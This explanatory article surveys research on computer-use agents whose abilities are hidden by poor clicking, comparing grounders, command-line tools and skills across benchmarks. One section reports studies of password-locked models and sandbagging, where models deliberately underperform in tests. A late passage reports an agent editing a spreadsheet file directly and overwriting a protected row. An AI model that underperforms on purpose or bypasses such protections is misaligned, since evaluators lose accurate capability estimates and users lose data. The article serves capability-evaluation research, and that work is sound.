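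Swapping two of the numbers gives a case in which either repair alone is enough for 5 tasks and 30 need both. This might be more typical of long tasks, in which several things can go wrong. The agent still completes 40 tasks with neither repair and 90 with both, but fixing clicking alone now brings the total to only 50, and fixing verification alone brings it to 55. Both repairs together add 50 tasks, but a team that tested only better clicking would see a gain of 10 and might conclude that the agent had little hidden ability.

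Averaging over the two orders doesn't solve the problem. Clicking gets an average gain of 22.5 tasks in both versions of the example, but developers can get most of the benefit from either repair alone in the first version and need both in the second.

Hu and colleagues use two scores to distinguish these cases. One is the share of failures that a single repair recovers by itself. For clicking, it is 35 out of 60 (58%) in the first version and 10 out of 60 (17%) in the second. The other is the share of successes under full repair that are lost when that one repair is left out. For clicking, it is 10 out of 90 (11%) in the first version and 35 out of 90 (39%) in the second. To calculate both scores for clicking and verification, researchers have to run all four combinations of the two repairs. An experiment that changes only the grounder covers only two of them.

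### Abilities hidden on purpose

With an ordinary agent, nobody knows in advance whether an ability is hidden or missing, so it is hard to tell how well any of these tests works. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem in 2024 by hiding abilities deliberately. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried several ways to recover the ability without the password. Because they knew how well each model did with the password, they could measure how much of the hidden ability each method recovered.

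The main tasks were writing code, solving maths problems, explaining mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice questions. On tasks with long answers, training on one good example often recovered most of the lost performance. The multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information.

Training on one area of maths also restored performance in the others, and examples from one field could unlock a different field even when the researchers had used a separate password for each. This supports checking for transfer as a test for hidden ability, since a few examples from one area are unlikely to teach a model several others.

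Some of the results show how a test can miss an existing ability. When the examples came from a weaker model, the locked models did better than that model but often stayed well below their real level. Examples from an area where the researchers hadn't locked the model didn't work well either. An agent's developers could make a similar mistake if they trained it on simple web forms, saw no improvement in its work in a video editor, and concluded that it had no hidden ability there.

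Reinforcement learning was less dependable than training on good examples. It often worked when the locked model was already right some of the time. It did worse on maths, where the locked model imitated a weak model that almost never found a correct solution. GTA1's training has the same limitation with targets the model never hits. If a model doesn't improve with reinforcement learning, that is therefore only weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

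Abilities that nobody hid on purpose may be harder to recover. A password is a simple rule, and Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the models to do the hidden tasks especially well. In a small experiment with simple functions, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked later. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a later study of models that deliberately underperform in tests, also cautions that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons.

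Hidden ability is easier to spot in an agent that misclicks than in a password-locked model, because the agent often writes down the correct step first. The locked model gives a poor answer and no sign of a better one. Researchers could also hide an ability on purpose by taking an agent that completes most OSWorld tasks and shifting each of its clicks by a random distance. They could then see which tests correctly predict its original score. If changing the grounder recovered only half of the lost tasks, a small gain from the same change in an unaltered agent would be weaker evidence that the ability was missing.

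### Why safety evaluators worry about low scores

AI companies test whether their models can do dangerous things before deciding how to release them. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that underestimating a model's abilities could lead to catastrophic decisions. Suppose an evaluator tests whether an agent can run an online scam from start to finish, and the agent fails because it can't operate a date picker. If that was the only obstacle, anyone can remove it by attaching a better grounder, and by then the company may have released the model.

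Donoway and colleagues explain why a missing ability is less worrying than a hidden one. Someone with little data and computing power may be able to bring out a hidden ability. Teaching a new one takes more information, and the amount is easier to predict.

An evaluator has less reason than a researcher to care whether an ability was already in the model or came from another tool. If a planner and a freely available grounder can run a scam together, the harm is much the same whichever of them recognised the icons. Password-locked models are a limited guide here, because they test whether a method can find abilities that the right prompt would reveal, not what a model could do with new tools or extensive further training.

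METR tries to avoid underestimating a model's ability by adjusting its setup before the main test. It first runs a new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a suitable harness and fixes any failures that seem unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model on a larger, separate set, so that it doesn't tune the harness to the tasks in the main test. It also checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish and whether it cheated. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

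Evaluators could do the same for clicking in computer use by testing each model twice, once with its own clicks and once with the best grounder available. If the two scores are close, better clicking alone is unlikely to make the model much more dangerous. But better clicking combined with better checking still might, as the two-by-two example shows.

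## What happens when only the clicking is fixed?

In 2025, two teams took general-purpose OpenAI models that clicked badly, kept them as planners, and had a small specialist model do the clicking. In both cases, the agent completed more than twice as many tasks with the specialist.

### Training a model to click

Xie and colleagues built Jedi, the grounder that raised GPT-4o's score on OSWorld. They trained Qwen2.5-VL, an open general-purpose model, on 4 million synthetic examples. Jedi has versions with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

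The examples cover icons, components and whole layouts. The researchers collected icon image files from open-source projects and websites, and extracted more from the program files of desktop software. For components, such as sliders and drop-down menus, language models wrote variations on standard web controls, and a program displayed each one and recorded where its parts were. For whole layouts, the researchers used design templates, which list the position of every element, and screenshots of real applications.

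A single slider can produce many examples. One of them runs from x = 600.5 at 0% to x = 1064.5 at 100%, so the right place to click for a saturation of s percent is

x = 600.5 + (1064.5 − 600.5) × s / 100.

For 24%, that gives x = 711.86. Recordings of people at work would rarely show anyone setting a slider to exactly 24%, but a program can generate an example for every value.

Some examples reverse the task, giving the model a box and asking it to describe the element inside, including what the element does. The project was fairly cheap. Generating the data with GPT-4o cost about $36,000, and training the larger model took about 30 hours on 64 graphics processors.

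The table compares the larger Jedi model with the model it started from and with the much bigger UI-TARS-72B on OSWorld-G, the researchers' own grounding test.

| Type of item | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Jedi-7B | UI-TARS-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching text | 45.6% | 65.9% | 69.4% |
| Recognising elements | 32.7% | 55.5% | 60.6% |
| Understanding layout | 41.9% | 57.7% | 62.9% |
| Fine-grained actions | 18.1% | 46.9% | 45.6% |
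| Refusing when the target is absent | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Overall | 31.4% | 54.1% | 57.1% |

The training helped most with fine-grained actions. It barely taught the model to refuse, although the training data included more than 2.6 million examples in which the instruction didn't match the screenshot. Jedi-7B correctly refused on only four of the 54 items.

Some of Jedi's errors would do no harm in practice. In one item, the instruction was to collapse a panel by clicking a right-pointing arrow. Jedi clicked the panel's "x" instead, which would also have closed the panel, but the answer counted as wrong.

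### Same planner, better clicks

To test Jedi on whole tasks, the researchers paired it with a general-purpose planner and added no other components, so that any gain would come from the grounding.

In the published abstract, Xie and colleagues report a rise from 23% to 51% on OSWorld with OpenAI's o3 as the planner. The project's website gives a rise from 5% to 27% with GPT-4o as the planner.

The GPT-4o comparison isn't quite fair, because Xie and colleagues allowed GPT-4o 15 steps on its own (5%) and 100 steps with Jedi (27%). With a 15-step limit, GPT-4o and Jedi completed 22.7% of tasks, so the extra steps account for about 4 of the 22 points. Both o3 results used a 100-step limit, according to Yutori's copy of the official leaderboard.

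| Planner | Step limit | Planner clicks for itself | Jedi-7B clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15 | 5.0% | 22.7% |
| o3 | 15 | 9.1% | 42.4% |
| o3 | 50 | 17.2% | 50.6% |
| o3 | 100 | 23.0% | 51.0% |

Each o3 figure comes from a single run, with a margin of error of up to 5 points either way, but the gains are far larger.

The prompts must have differed somewhat, because o3 has to give a screen position when it clicks for itself and describe the target in a sentence when it works with Jedi. Writing the description might also help a model reason about the step, so better clicks may not account for the whole gain.

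The step limit affects how much harm bad clicking seems to do, because an agent that misses a button can use spare steps to try again. o3 alone more than doubled its score when the limit rose from 15 to 100 steps, while the pair gained almost nothing after 50. Even so, the pair completed far more tasks in 15 steps than o3 alone did in 100.

The table also shows that poor clicking can hide most of a better planner's advantage. With a 15-step limit, replacing GPT-4o with o3 adds only 4 points if each model clicks for itself, but almost 20 if Jedi clicks for both.

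Part of those 20 points comes from a change in the test. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) announced the revised benchmark in July, after the GPT-4o runs, and the o3 results use the revised version. An agent that combined o3 with the small GTA1 grounder scored 8 points higher on the revision than on the original. If the revision raised scores by the same amount here, about 12 of the 20 points still come from the better planner.

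### Was it the planner's ability or Jedi's?

Jedi works from one short instruction at a time, so o3 or GPT-4o must have worked out the sequence of steps for the whole task. But Jedi may have contributed in two other ways.

One is knowledge of icons. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the button that rotates a PDF has a curved arrow and no label. Jedi found it, but the original Qwen model clicked elsewhere.

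A further experiment suggests that Jedi didn't have much knowledge of software to contribute. When the researchers rewrote the OSWorld-G instructions so that they required no such knowledge, Jedi-7B's accuracy rose from 54.1% to 63.8%, level with UI-TARS-72B. So Jedi could locate controls about as accurately as the larger model, but it had less knowledge of what they do.

Familiarity with the test may also have helped. Jedi's training data included 2,000 screenshots from earlier agents' runs on OSWorld, with boxes around almost 184,000 elements. The screenshots didn't show how to complete the tasks, but they did show the same applications and perhaps some of the same screens. OSWorld-G's screenshots also come from such runs, so Jedi's score there may be inflated too.

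UGround is a useful check because it learned mainly from web pages and had less exposure to OSWorld than Jedi. The second team paired it with GPT-4o on a selection of OSWorld tasks. Within 15 steps, the pair completed 16.1% of them, compared with 6.8% for GPT-4o alone. That 9-point gain is about half of Jedi's. But UGround is also less accurate than Jedi, scoring 36.4% on OSWorld-G, so Jedi's greater exposure to OSWorld probably explains only part of the difference.

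Most of the improvement with Jedi therefore seems to come from planning ability that o3 and GPT-4o already had. That ability was modest, at least in GPT-4o. With Jedi and 100 steps, GPT-4o completed about 72% of the tasks in the code editor Visual Studio Code, but only 11% of those in LibreOffice's spreadsheet program and 12% of those that involved several applications. Some of the spreadsheet failures may still have been misclicks on small cells. Misclicks are a less likely explanation for the failures with several applications, because those tasks use mostly the same kinds of buttons and menus as the others.

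GPT-4o was also inconsistent. The researchers ran each task four times, and the pair succeeded at least once on 38.9% of the tasks but completed only 27.0% in an average run. So even after the clicking improved, some of the pair's ability remained hidden because it completed some tasks on only some attempts.

### Is grounding really worth more than planning?

The second team, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), tried to measure whether an agent gains more from a better grounder or a better planner. Their benchmark, *MMBench-GUI*, has four levels. The first consists of questions about screenshots, and the second tests grounding. The third has 719 single-application tasks, mostly from existing benchmarks, and the fourth has 248 tasks that each use several applications. Agents see only screenshots.

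GPT-4o's results on the first two levels show that a model can read a screen without being able to point accurately at what is on it. GPT-4o scored between 53 and 60 on the questions, depending on their difficulty, while UI-TARS-72B scored between 36 and 42. On the grounding test, however, GPT-4o hit 2.9% of the targets and UI-TARS-72B hit 74.3%.

The researchers then paired GPT-4o with two small models, UGround and UI-TARS-1.5-7B. UGround hit 65.7% of the targets and UI-TARS-1.5-7B hit 64.3%. UI-TARS-1.5-7B can also plan and carry out tasks by itself. The next table shows the share of single-application tasks each agent completed within 50 steps. The middle columns separate the Linux tasks, which come from OSWorld, from those on Windows, macOS, Android and the web.

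| Agent | Linux | Other platforms | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 11.6% | 8.0% | 9.4% |
| GPT-4o with UGround | 19.5% | 28.4% | 25.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B alone | 29.8% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o with UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 22.9% | 28.8% | 26.6% |

(Wang and colleagues also quote lower figures for some of these agents as success rates, but those come from a score that rewards finishing early.)

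With UI-TARS-1.5-7B doing the clicking, GPT-4o completed 2.8 times as many tasks, a gain of 17 points. The researchers also tested better planning with about the same grounding. UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 23.0% of tasks alone and 26.6% with GPT-4o planning for it, a gain of under 4 points. They conclude that grounding is the main bottleneck and that better planning adds little once grounding is good enough.

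The two changes differ in size, though. The first takes an agent from hitting almost none of its targets to nearly two-thirds of them. The second replaces a mediocre planner with another that may be only slightly better. A stronger planner can make a large difference when the grounder is good. In Jedi's results, o3 did far better than GPT-4o with the same model clicking.

The small average gain from planning also combines two opposite effects. GPT-4o's planning raised UI-TARS's score from 19.0% to 28.8% outside Linux but lowered it from 29.8% to 22.9% on Linux. The drop may have occurred because UI-TARS was particularly well prepared for the OSWorld tasks, or because some information was lost between the two models. On the other platforms, better planning added about 10 points and better clicking about 21, so clicking still mattered more for GPT-4o, but by a factor of two instead of nearly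 five.

GPT-4o probably did the planning when it was paired with UI-TARS. UI-TARS can complete tasks by itself, so it could have done some of the planning, but GPT-4o did almost as well with UGround, which specialises in finding targets. With better clicks, GPT-4o's planning proved roughly as good as that of a specialist model with 7 billion parameters.

### A straight line, or a curve that flattens?

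Wang and colleagues also report that task success rises roughly linearly with grounding accuracy. If that were true at every level of accuracy, each additional point of accuracy would raise task success by about the same amount.

Their data can't establish this for a fixed planner, because most of the agents they compare differ in planning as well as clicking. GPT-4o is the only planner that appears with several grounders, and those results fall at only two levels of accuracy, about 3% and 65%. A straight line fits any two points, so they can't show whether the relationship is curved.

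Raising grounding accuracy from 2.9% to 64.3% added 17.25 points to GPT-4o's task success rate, or 0.28 points for each point of accuracy. If that trend continued, perfect accuracy would bring GPT-4o's success rate to about 37%, and it would still fail almost two-thirds of these fairly short tasks. This estimate is probably too high if the gains get smaller as clicking improves.

There is some evidence that they do. With o3 as the planner, agents have used three grounders of increasing accuracy:

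| Grounder | ScreenSpot-Pro accuracy | OSWorld-Verified tasks completed with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Jedi-7B | 39.5% | 51.0% |
| GTA1-7B | 50.1% | 53.1% |
| GTA1-32B | 63.6% | 55.4% |

Jedi had raised o3's score by 28 points. The next 24 points of grounding accuracy added only about 4 points of task success. Even that may overstate the benefit of better grounding, because the GTA1 agents also had a judge model that chose among several proposed actions, and the judge alone added about 2 points. Differences this small could also be due to chance.

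The curve probably flattens because Jedi already hit most of the targets that mattered in these tasks, and an agent can recover from an occasional miss but not from missing nearly every time.

Better clicks helped less on tasks that use several applications. In MMBench-GUI, GPT-4o completed 3.7% of these tasks on its own, 4.3% with UGround and 8.8% with UI-TARS-1.5-7B. Wang and colleagues blame the low scores on limited memory and missing actions more than on perception or planning. Several agents couldn't attempt the web tasks because they had no action for switching between browser tabs.

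### Do current models still need a separate grounder?

In July 2025, the best single model on the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 43.9% of the tasks. Pairs of models scored higher, with o3 and Jedi completing 51.0% and Simular's Agent S2.5 completing 56.0% with o3. By itself, o3 was a poor computer-use agent, but when a second model did the clicking, it overtook models that had been trained to use computers.

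By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had completed 86.0% of tasks while producing all its own clicks. The only system that scored higher also used code. The best combined system that didn't use code, a UiPath agent from December 2025 built on Claude Opus 4.5, completed 67.1%. Developers may have stopped submitting combined systems, but they also have less reason to build them now.

A separate grounder could make the strongest models worse. GPT-6 Astra is far more accurate than GTA1-32B on ScreenSpot-Pro, so having GTA1 place Astra's clicks would probably add misses. Astra's written description of the target can also leave out details that Astra used to choose it.

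The leaderboard includes one large recent gain from building an agent around a frontier model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 72.1% of tasks by itself and 81.5% as part of an agent from the company Pointer. But Pointer's agent can write code, so the 9-point difference doesn't measure the effect of better clicks alone.

If misclicks cause 5% to 10% of the strongest models' failures, the gain from fixing only the clicking has shrunk from 28 points for o3 to about one point for Fable 5, at least on short desktop tasks.

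### Does the model already know where the button is?

Jedi revealed planning ability by taking over the clicking from the planner. A model might also have hidden grounding ability if it can locate a button internally but fails to output the right coordinates.

Researchers can look for this in a model's attention. As a model processes text and images, attention weights control how much information each token takes from the others. The weights that connect a word in the instruction to the patches of a screenshot form a heat map. If the instruction mentions the Save button, the hottest patch may be on that button even when the model writes coordinates for somewhere else. A model has many such maps because it calculates attention repeatedly in separate units called heads.

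*Attention-driven GUI Grounding* (2024) presents TAG, a method that turns these maps into clicks. TAG selects certain tokens from a specially constructed prompt and combines their attention maps to find the target. The researchers applied it to MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open general-purpose model, without further training. The resulting clicks were significantly more accurate than the coordinates the model wrote, and about as accurate as those of some models trained specifically for grounding.

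This is good evidence of hidden grounding, because the method adds no second model and doesn't change MiniCPM. Information about the target's position was already inside MiniCPM, but much of it didn't reach the written answer. GUI-Actor's results also support this, since a small pointing component could extract accurate locations from a model whose other parts stayed unchanged.

The hidden ability has limits. TAG worked particularly well for text, which is usually easier to locate than icons. According to *Trifuse* (2026), TAG still lags behind models trained on labelled screenshots, and *GUI-AIMA* (2025) describes TAG's way of combining the maps as simple but often inaccurate.

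These two papers improve on TAG in different ways. *Trifuse* combines the attention maps with software that reads on-screen text and with written captions for the icons. It needs no labelled screenshots, but part of its ability comes from the added tools.

*GUI-AIMA* instead trains the attention itself, rewarding the model for concentrating on the patches that cover the target. After a single round of training on 101,000 screenshots, a model with 3 billion parameters outperformed others of similar size and competed with much larger ones. This suggests that attention is a good place to start, but a model can also learn a lot about icons and layouts from that many screenshots, so the gain probably comes from both existing and new ability.

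Outsiders don't normally have access to the attention maps of the strongest commercial models, but they can still test these models by cropping, which needs only the model's answers. In Li and colleagues' experiment, cropping the screenshot around OS-Atlas-7B's first guess more than doubled its accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro. The crop only gave the model a sharper view, so the model could already recognise many of the targets it had missed, and its first guesses were close enough for the crop to include them.

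The further gain when GPT-4o directed the search is different because it came from GPT-4o's knowledge rather than OS-Atlas's. The same experiment reveals a hidden ability in GPT-4o, which could find almost none of the targets by itself but had enough knowledge of professional software layouts to help OS-Atlas find them.

In Ji and colleagues' test, boxes that Gemini 2.5 Flash had drawn itself helped it set controls correctly. Because no second model supplied the boxes, the gain counts as hidden grounding. A harness could use this by asking for the box first and then the click, though that would add a request to the model for each difficult control.

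## What happens when the agent bypasses the screen?

An agent that can send commands to a program doesn't need to click. If poor clicking were the only thing limiting a model, it should do much better with commands, because it could carry out its plans. Studies from 2025 and 2026 tested this prediction and got mixed results. One model's score nearly doubled, while others fell by half or more.

Bypassing the screen is a bigger change than attaching a new grounder. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which the agent had to copy a spreadsheet's "Revenue" column to a new sheet. Working only through the screen, the agent failed to select the column. With ready-made tools for creating a sheet and copying data, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed the task and then switched to the new sheet to check the result.

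The tools changed at least three things at once. They made the action precise, because the agent could specify the column instead of clicking on it. They could also improve feedback, because a command usually returns a result or an error message. And they supplied know-how, because someone had already worked out how to copy the data and packaged the method as a single step. Better precision and feedback remove obstacles, but the know-how may give the model an ability it didn't have.

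### The same tasks by screen and by command

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful comparison of agents that use the screen with agents that use a command-line interface (CLI). It covers 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications, including Audacity, FreeCAD and LibreOffice. Both kinds of agent got the same instructions and starting files, and the same scripts checked the final result. The instructions described only the outcome, so they didn't favour either method.

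The rules limited the screen agents to the mouse and keyboard and barred them from opening a terminal. The command-line agents had to use CLI-Anything, a collection of ready-made commands for each application. They could read files but not edit them directly. This rule kept agents that program well from avoiding the application altogether, so the results don't show what an unrestricted coding agent could do.

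| Model | Tasks completed by screen | Tasks completed by command |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not tested | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.5 with repaired commands | Not tested | 69.3% |

The best screen agent scored 59.1% and the best command-line agent scored 48.2%, but the two used different models. The three models that used both methods did far worse with commands than with the screen, the opposite of the prediction.

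The main reason is that commands were missing or didn't work as documented. Zhou and colleagues read 80 failed runs by GPT-5.5 and attributed 75 of them mainly to these problems. In one Audacity task, the agent had to add four chapter labels to an audiobook. Every screen agent succeeded, but every command-line agent failed because the commands couldn't reliably create the labels.

The reverse happened in draw.io, a diagram program, where the task was to draw a four-page diagram with named shapes and connecting lines. Every command-line agent finished it, but the screen agents ran out of steps with much of the diagram still missing. Drawing that many shapes by mouse takes many steps even if every click lands, so bad aim may not be the cause.

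### Repairing the commands

To find out how much the missing commands mattered, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.5 repair the command set, using OpenAI's coding agent Codex. GPT-5.5 first read the code for the existing commands and for the verifier, the program that checks the final result. For each property the verifier could check, it judged whether a command could reliably produce the required result. Only 37.6% of the properties passed this test. GPT-5.5 then added or fixed commands for the rest, tested their output with the real verifier until every check passed, and updated the documentation. The researchers inspected each stage before the next began.

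With the repaired commands, GPT-5.5 completed 69.3% of the tasks. In the note-taking and reference programs Obsidian and Zotero, its success rate rose from 22% to 82%. GPT-5.5 didn't improve on web tasks, and it completed slightly fewer spreadsheet and document tasks. Those drops are only two or three tasks each and could be chance.

Some knowledge of the test leaked into the repair. GPT-5.5 built exactly the functions the verifier checks, in a form the verifier accepts. A developer who hadn't seen the verifier would probably have missed some of them and spent time on others the test never uses. The list of new commands may also hint at what a task requires. For these reasons, Zhou and colleagues treat 69.3% as an upper limit and don't claim that the repaired commands would work as well on new tasks.

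Even after the repair, the agent had to choose the right commands, put them in order and fill in the names and values. It failed 30.7% of the tasks even though a working command existed for every check. Much of the 21-point gain therefore looks like planning ability that the agent already had but couldn't use with the incomplete commands. A cleaner test would repair the commands using the checks for half the tasks and then measure the agent on the other half.

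The result also doesn't show that commands are better than the screen. GPT-5.5 never attempted these tasks through the screen, and with the original commands it completed twice as many as GPT-5.4, so it might have beaten GPT-5.4's 59.1% through the screen too. The commands were faster, averaging 163 seconds per task after the repair, while GPT-5.4 averaged 456 seconds through the screen.

### Prepared skills on a Mac

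*MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger benefit from bypassing the screen, at least for one model. It tested the same models in three harnesses on 676 tasks in 25 Mac applications. The first harness allows only screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The second, AgentS3, divides the work among several agents and has a wider range of actions. The third, OpenClaw, can run shell commands and AppleScript (Apple's language for controlling applications), and has a library of skills (prepared methods for particular jobs).

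Claude Opus 4.6 completed 39.2% of the tasks with the screen alone and 73.7% with OpenClaw. To see how much the skills contributed, Fu and colleagues separated the tasks that a skill covered from the tasks that no skill covered, leaving out unclear cases.

| Model and tasks | Screen only | AgentS3 | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, all tasks | 39.2% | 66.9% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, skill available | 55.9% | 84.3% | 89.4% |
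| Claude Opus 4.6, no skill | 16.2% | 48.8% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5.4, all tasks | 58.4% | 58.9% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.4, skill available | 67.6% | 72.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.4, no skill | 45.6% | 41.9% | 33.8% |

The paper concludes that OpenClaw's advantage comes mainly from its skills. With Opus, OpenClaw's lead over AgentS3 does disappear when no skill is available, but its lead over working through the screen shrinks only from 33 points to 29. Skills therefore can't explain most of what Opus gained by bypassing the screen.

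GPT-5.4 scored 10 points higher with OpenClaw than with the screen on tasks that had a skill, and 12 points lower on tasks that didn't. Five of the eight models did worse with OpenClaw than with the screen when they had no skill. Two of those five, both small InternVL models, couldn't write commands in the format OpenClaw requires and scored zero.

Tasks without a skill were also harder in general. Opus's score with AgentS3, which doesn't use the skill library, fell from 84.3% on tasks with a skill to 48.8% on tasks without one. Judging the skills by OpenClaw's drop from 89.4% to 45.6% alone would therefore greatly overestimate their value.

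Opus's low screen score may partly reflect a harness that suited it poorly. On tasks involving several applications, it scored zero on changing system settings through the screen, while Qwen3VL-32B, a much smaller open model, scored 55%. There seem to be only about 20 of these checks, but a zero from a strong model suggests that something specific went wrong. If so, a better screen harness could have recovered some of the 34 points without letting the agent use commands.

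### Solved once or solved every time

MacAgentBench also shows how consistent the agents were. With OpenClaw, Opus solved 85.2% of the tasks at least once in four tries, but only 58.6% on all four. If every task had the same 73.7% chance of success, the figures would be

1 − (1 − 0.737)⁴ = 99.5% and 0.737⁴ = 29.5%.

The real figures are much closer together, so the tasks must vary a good deal in difficulty. Opus nearly always succeeded on some and nearly always failed on others, with about a quarter in between.

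The four tries were probably four versions of the same task rather than exact repeats. The researchers made the 676 tasks by writing four versions of each of 169 originals, with different names, dates and wording, and the published four-try percentages all correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 169. An agent that passed three of the four may have been unlucky once or misread one of the wordings.

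Retrying didn't make up for the limits of the screen for Opus. With screenshots alone, it solved 48.5% of the tasks at least once in four tries, well below the 73.7% it averaged on a single try with OpenClaw. Most of what held it back on the screen persisted from one try to the next. GPT-5.4, by contrast, solved 79.9% of the tasks at least once by screen and 82.8% with OpenClaw, so given repeated tries it could do nearly as much with the mouse as with commands.

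### Adding tools without removing the mouse

An agent can also keep using the mouse and use commands where they help. Jia and colleagues gave agents 158 tools for OSWorld tasks through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to other software. At each step, the agent could call a tool or act on the screen.

OpenAI's o3 is the most useful case because it was also paired with the grounder Jedi. The next table compares the two kinds of help.

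| How o3 worked | 15 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Screen only, in Jia and colleagues' test | 8.3% | 12.8% |
| Screen and tools | 20.4% | 25.2% |
| Screen, with Jedi clicking | 42.4% | 50.6% |

The tools more than doubled o3's score with 15 steps and nearly doubled it with 50, but better clicking helped far more. The two setups differed in other ways, though o3 alone scored about the same in both, 8.3% and 9.1% with 15 steps. The tools most likely helped less because they replaced only some of the clicks. The researchers judged that a tool could make the work more efficient in 250 of the 361 tasks, and even those often needed several tools or some clicking. If o3 used a tool for one step and then missed a button in the next, it still failed the task.

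Models that already clicked well gained less. With 50 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet improved from 40.1% to 43.3%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was about as weak as o3 when using the screen, improved from 13.3% to 27.2%. This is what one would expect if poor clicking had been hiding some of the weaker models' ability.

But the tools also contained know-how, some of which came from the test itself. Jia and colleagues had o3 write code to solve each OSWorld task, kept the code that worked, and turned it into 72 tools. They combined these with 192 existing tools, and at least two reviewers checked each one to remove duplicates and tools that suited only one task. This review should have removed the tools that most obviously gave away a solution, but some of the rest may still do exactly what a particular task needs, because they began as code that solved it.

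### How much of OSWorld requires clicking?

Agents can avoid much of the clicking in OSWorld even without special tools. The research group Epoch AI reviewed all 361 tasks that don't need a Google account and found that an agent can do about 15% of them entirely in a terminal. In a further 30%, it can replace much of the clicking with scripts. One researcher classified every task, and a second checked a random sample.

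Some of the terminal tasks, such as force-quitting a frozen program from the command line, are meant to be done that way. In others, the agent can choose. For example, it can install a Visual Studio Code extension through the menus or with one command. To fill the blank cells in a spreadsheet with the values above them, a person would probably use the spreadsheet program, but a short Python script can make the same change to the file.

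A low or middling OSWorld score therefore says little about clicking. An agent that could do all of the scriptable tasks and nothing else would score about 45%. High scores are more informative. An agent that completes 86% of the tasks, as Claude Fable 5 did, must have completed at least

(86 − 45) / 55 ≈ 75%

of the tasks that do need the graphical interface. But a rise from 10% to 45% could in principle come entirely from better scripting.

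Even without a code tool, a model can run code by opening a terminal on the screen and typing into it. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install Python packages for handling spreadsheets even though its harness had no tool for running code. Zhou and colleagues banned opening a terminal to prevent this.

*Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) tested coding agents on OSWorld-Verified without any special system for controlling the screen. GPT-5.5 in Codex completed 54.0% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code completed 49.9%. After an audit, the figures rose to 71.8% and 68.5%. Both models still did better as screen agents, at 78.7% and 78.0%. So these models could complete much of a benchmark built around clicking by writing code, but bypassing the screen didn't reveal any overall ability that their screen scores had missed.

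The pattern is similar on phones. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), Opus 4.7 operated Android phones through commands and completed 71.8% of the 116 tasks in the AndroidWorld benchmark. That is slightly more than the 69.3% completed by GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, a small model that uses the screen, but the models are too different for this to be a fair test of the two methods. The paper counts 13 of the tasks as impossible without the screen. Opus completed 80.9% of the other 103, which accounts for its whole score, so it evidently completed none of the 13.

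### Precision, feedback or know-how?

Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of know-how alone by adding step-by-step instructions to 176 tasks for a screen agent and keeping everything else the same. The instructions included which menus to open, which buttons to press and when to save. For a task that involved naming three audio tracks, they explained how to add a track, where to find its name and how to change it.

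With the instructions, GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 59.7% to 60.2%, a gain of one task. It also worked about a fifth faster, so it did use them, but evidently few of its failures had come from not knowing the steps. Weaker agents in less familiar software can benefit much more, as Claude Sonnet 4 did when Dai and colleagues gave it written plans for Salesforce.

The Mac tasks without a skill come closest to the opposite test. On these tasks, OpenClaw gave Opus 4.6 precise commands and text feedback but no prepared method, and the model still scored 29 points higher than it did with the screen. Across all tasks, it averaged 8.6 steps with OpenClaw and 27.1 with the screen. Taking fewer steps gave it fewer chances to make a mistake and made it less likely to reach the 50-step limit.

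No study here separates precision from feedback, although a harness could do so fairly easily. It could improve only precision by letting the agent choose a button by name and returning nothing except a new screenshot. It could improve only feedback by leaving the agent to aim its own clicks and reporting in words which control each click hit. A third change, adding written instructions, would supply the know-how. Testing every combination of the three changes would take 2³ = 8 versions of the agent, and would also show whether the changes work better together, as fixes to clicking and verification might.

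Until someone runs such a test, a gain from bypassing the screen can't be credited to better precision alone. Opus's 29-point gain may come as much from error messages as from the absence of misclicks. Error messages could even matter more for an agent that often fails to notice missed clicks.

### What an agent loses without the screen

An agent that switches from the screen to commands also loses the know-how built into the interface. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to add a sphere to a FreeCAD model and label it "Planet". FreeCAD gives every object an internal name as well as a visible label, and adding a sphere through the menu automatically gives it the internal name "Sphere". The command-line agent gave its object the internal name "Planet", so the checks for "Sphere" failed. A screen agent could have got this right without knowing that internal names exist.

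In another task, the agent had to change Audacity's default sample format, a sound-quality setting. The commands didn't cover the program's preferences, so the agent guessed from the information it could see and chose an option with a similar name, leaving the real setting unchanged. A person would look for the setting by name in the preferences window.

The long workflows in *OSWORLD 2.0* show how bypassing the screen can cause errors in office work. GPT-5.5, which worked there mainly through code and files, had to add approved purchases to an order form in a spreadsheet. It directly edited the XML, the structured text that modern spreadsheet files store in compressed form, and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the purchases as new rows. A spreadsheet program can refuse to change protected cells, but a script that edits the file directly bypasses that check.

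Claude Opus 4.7, which worked more through the visible interface, left the protected row intact but missed an approval that arrived late. The two models failed for different reasons, and perfect clicking wouldn't have prevented either failure.

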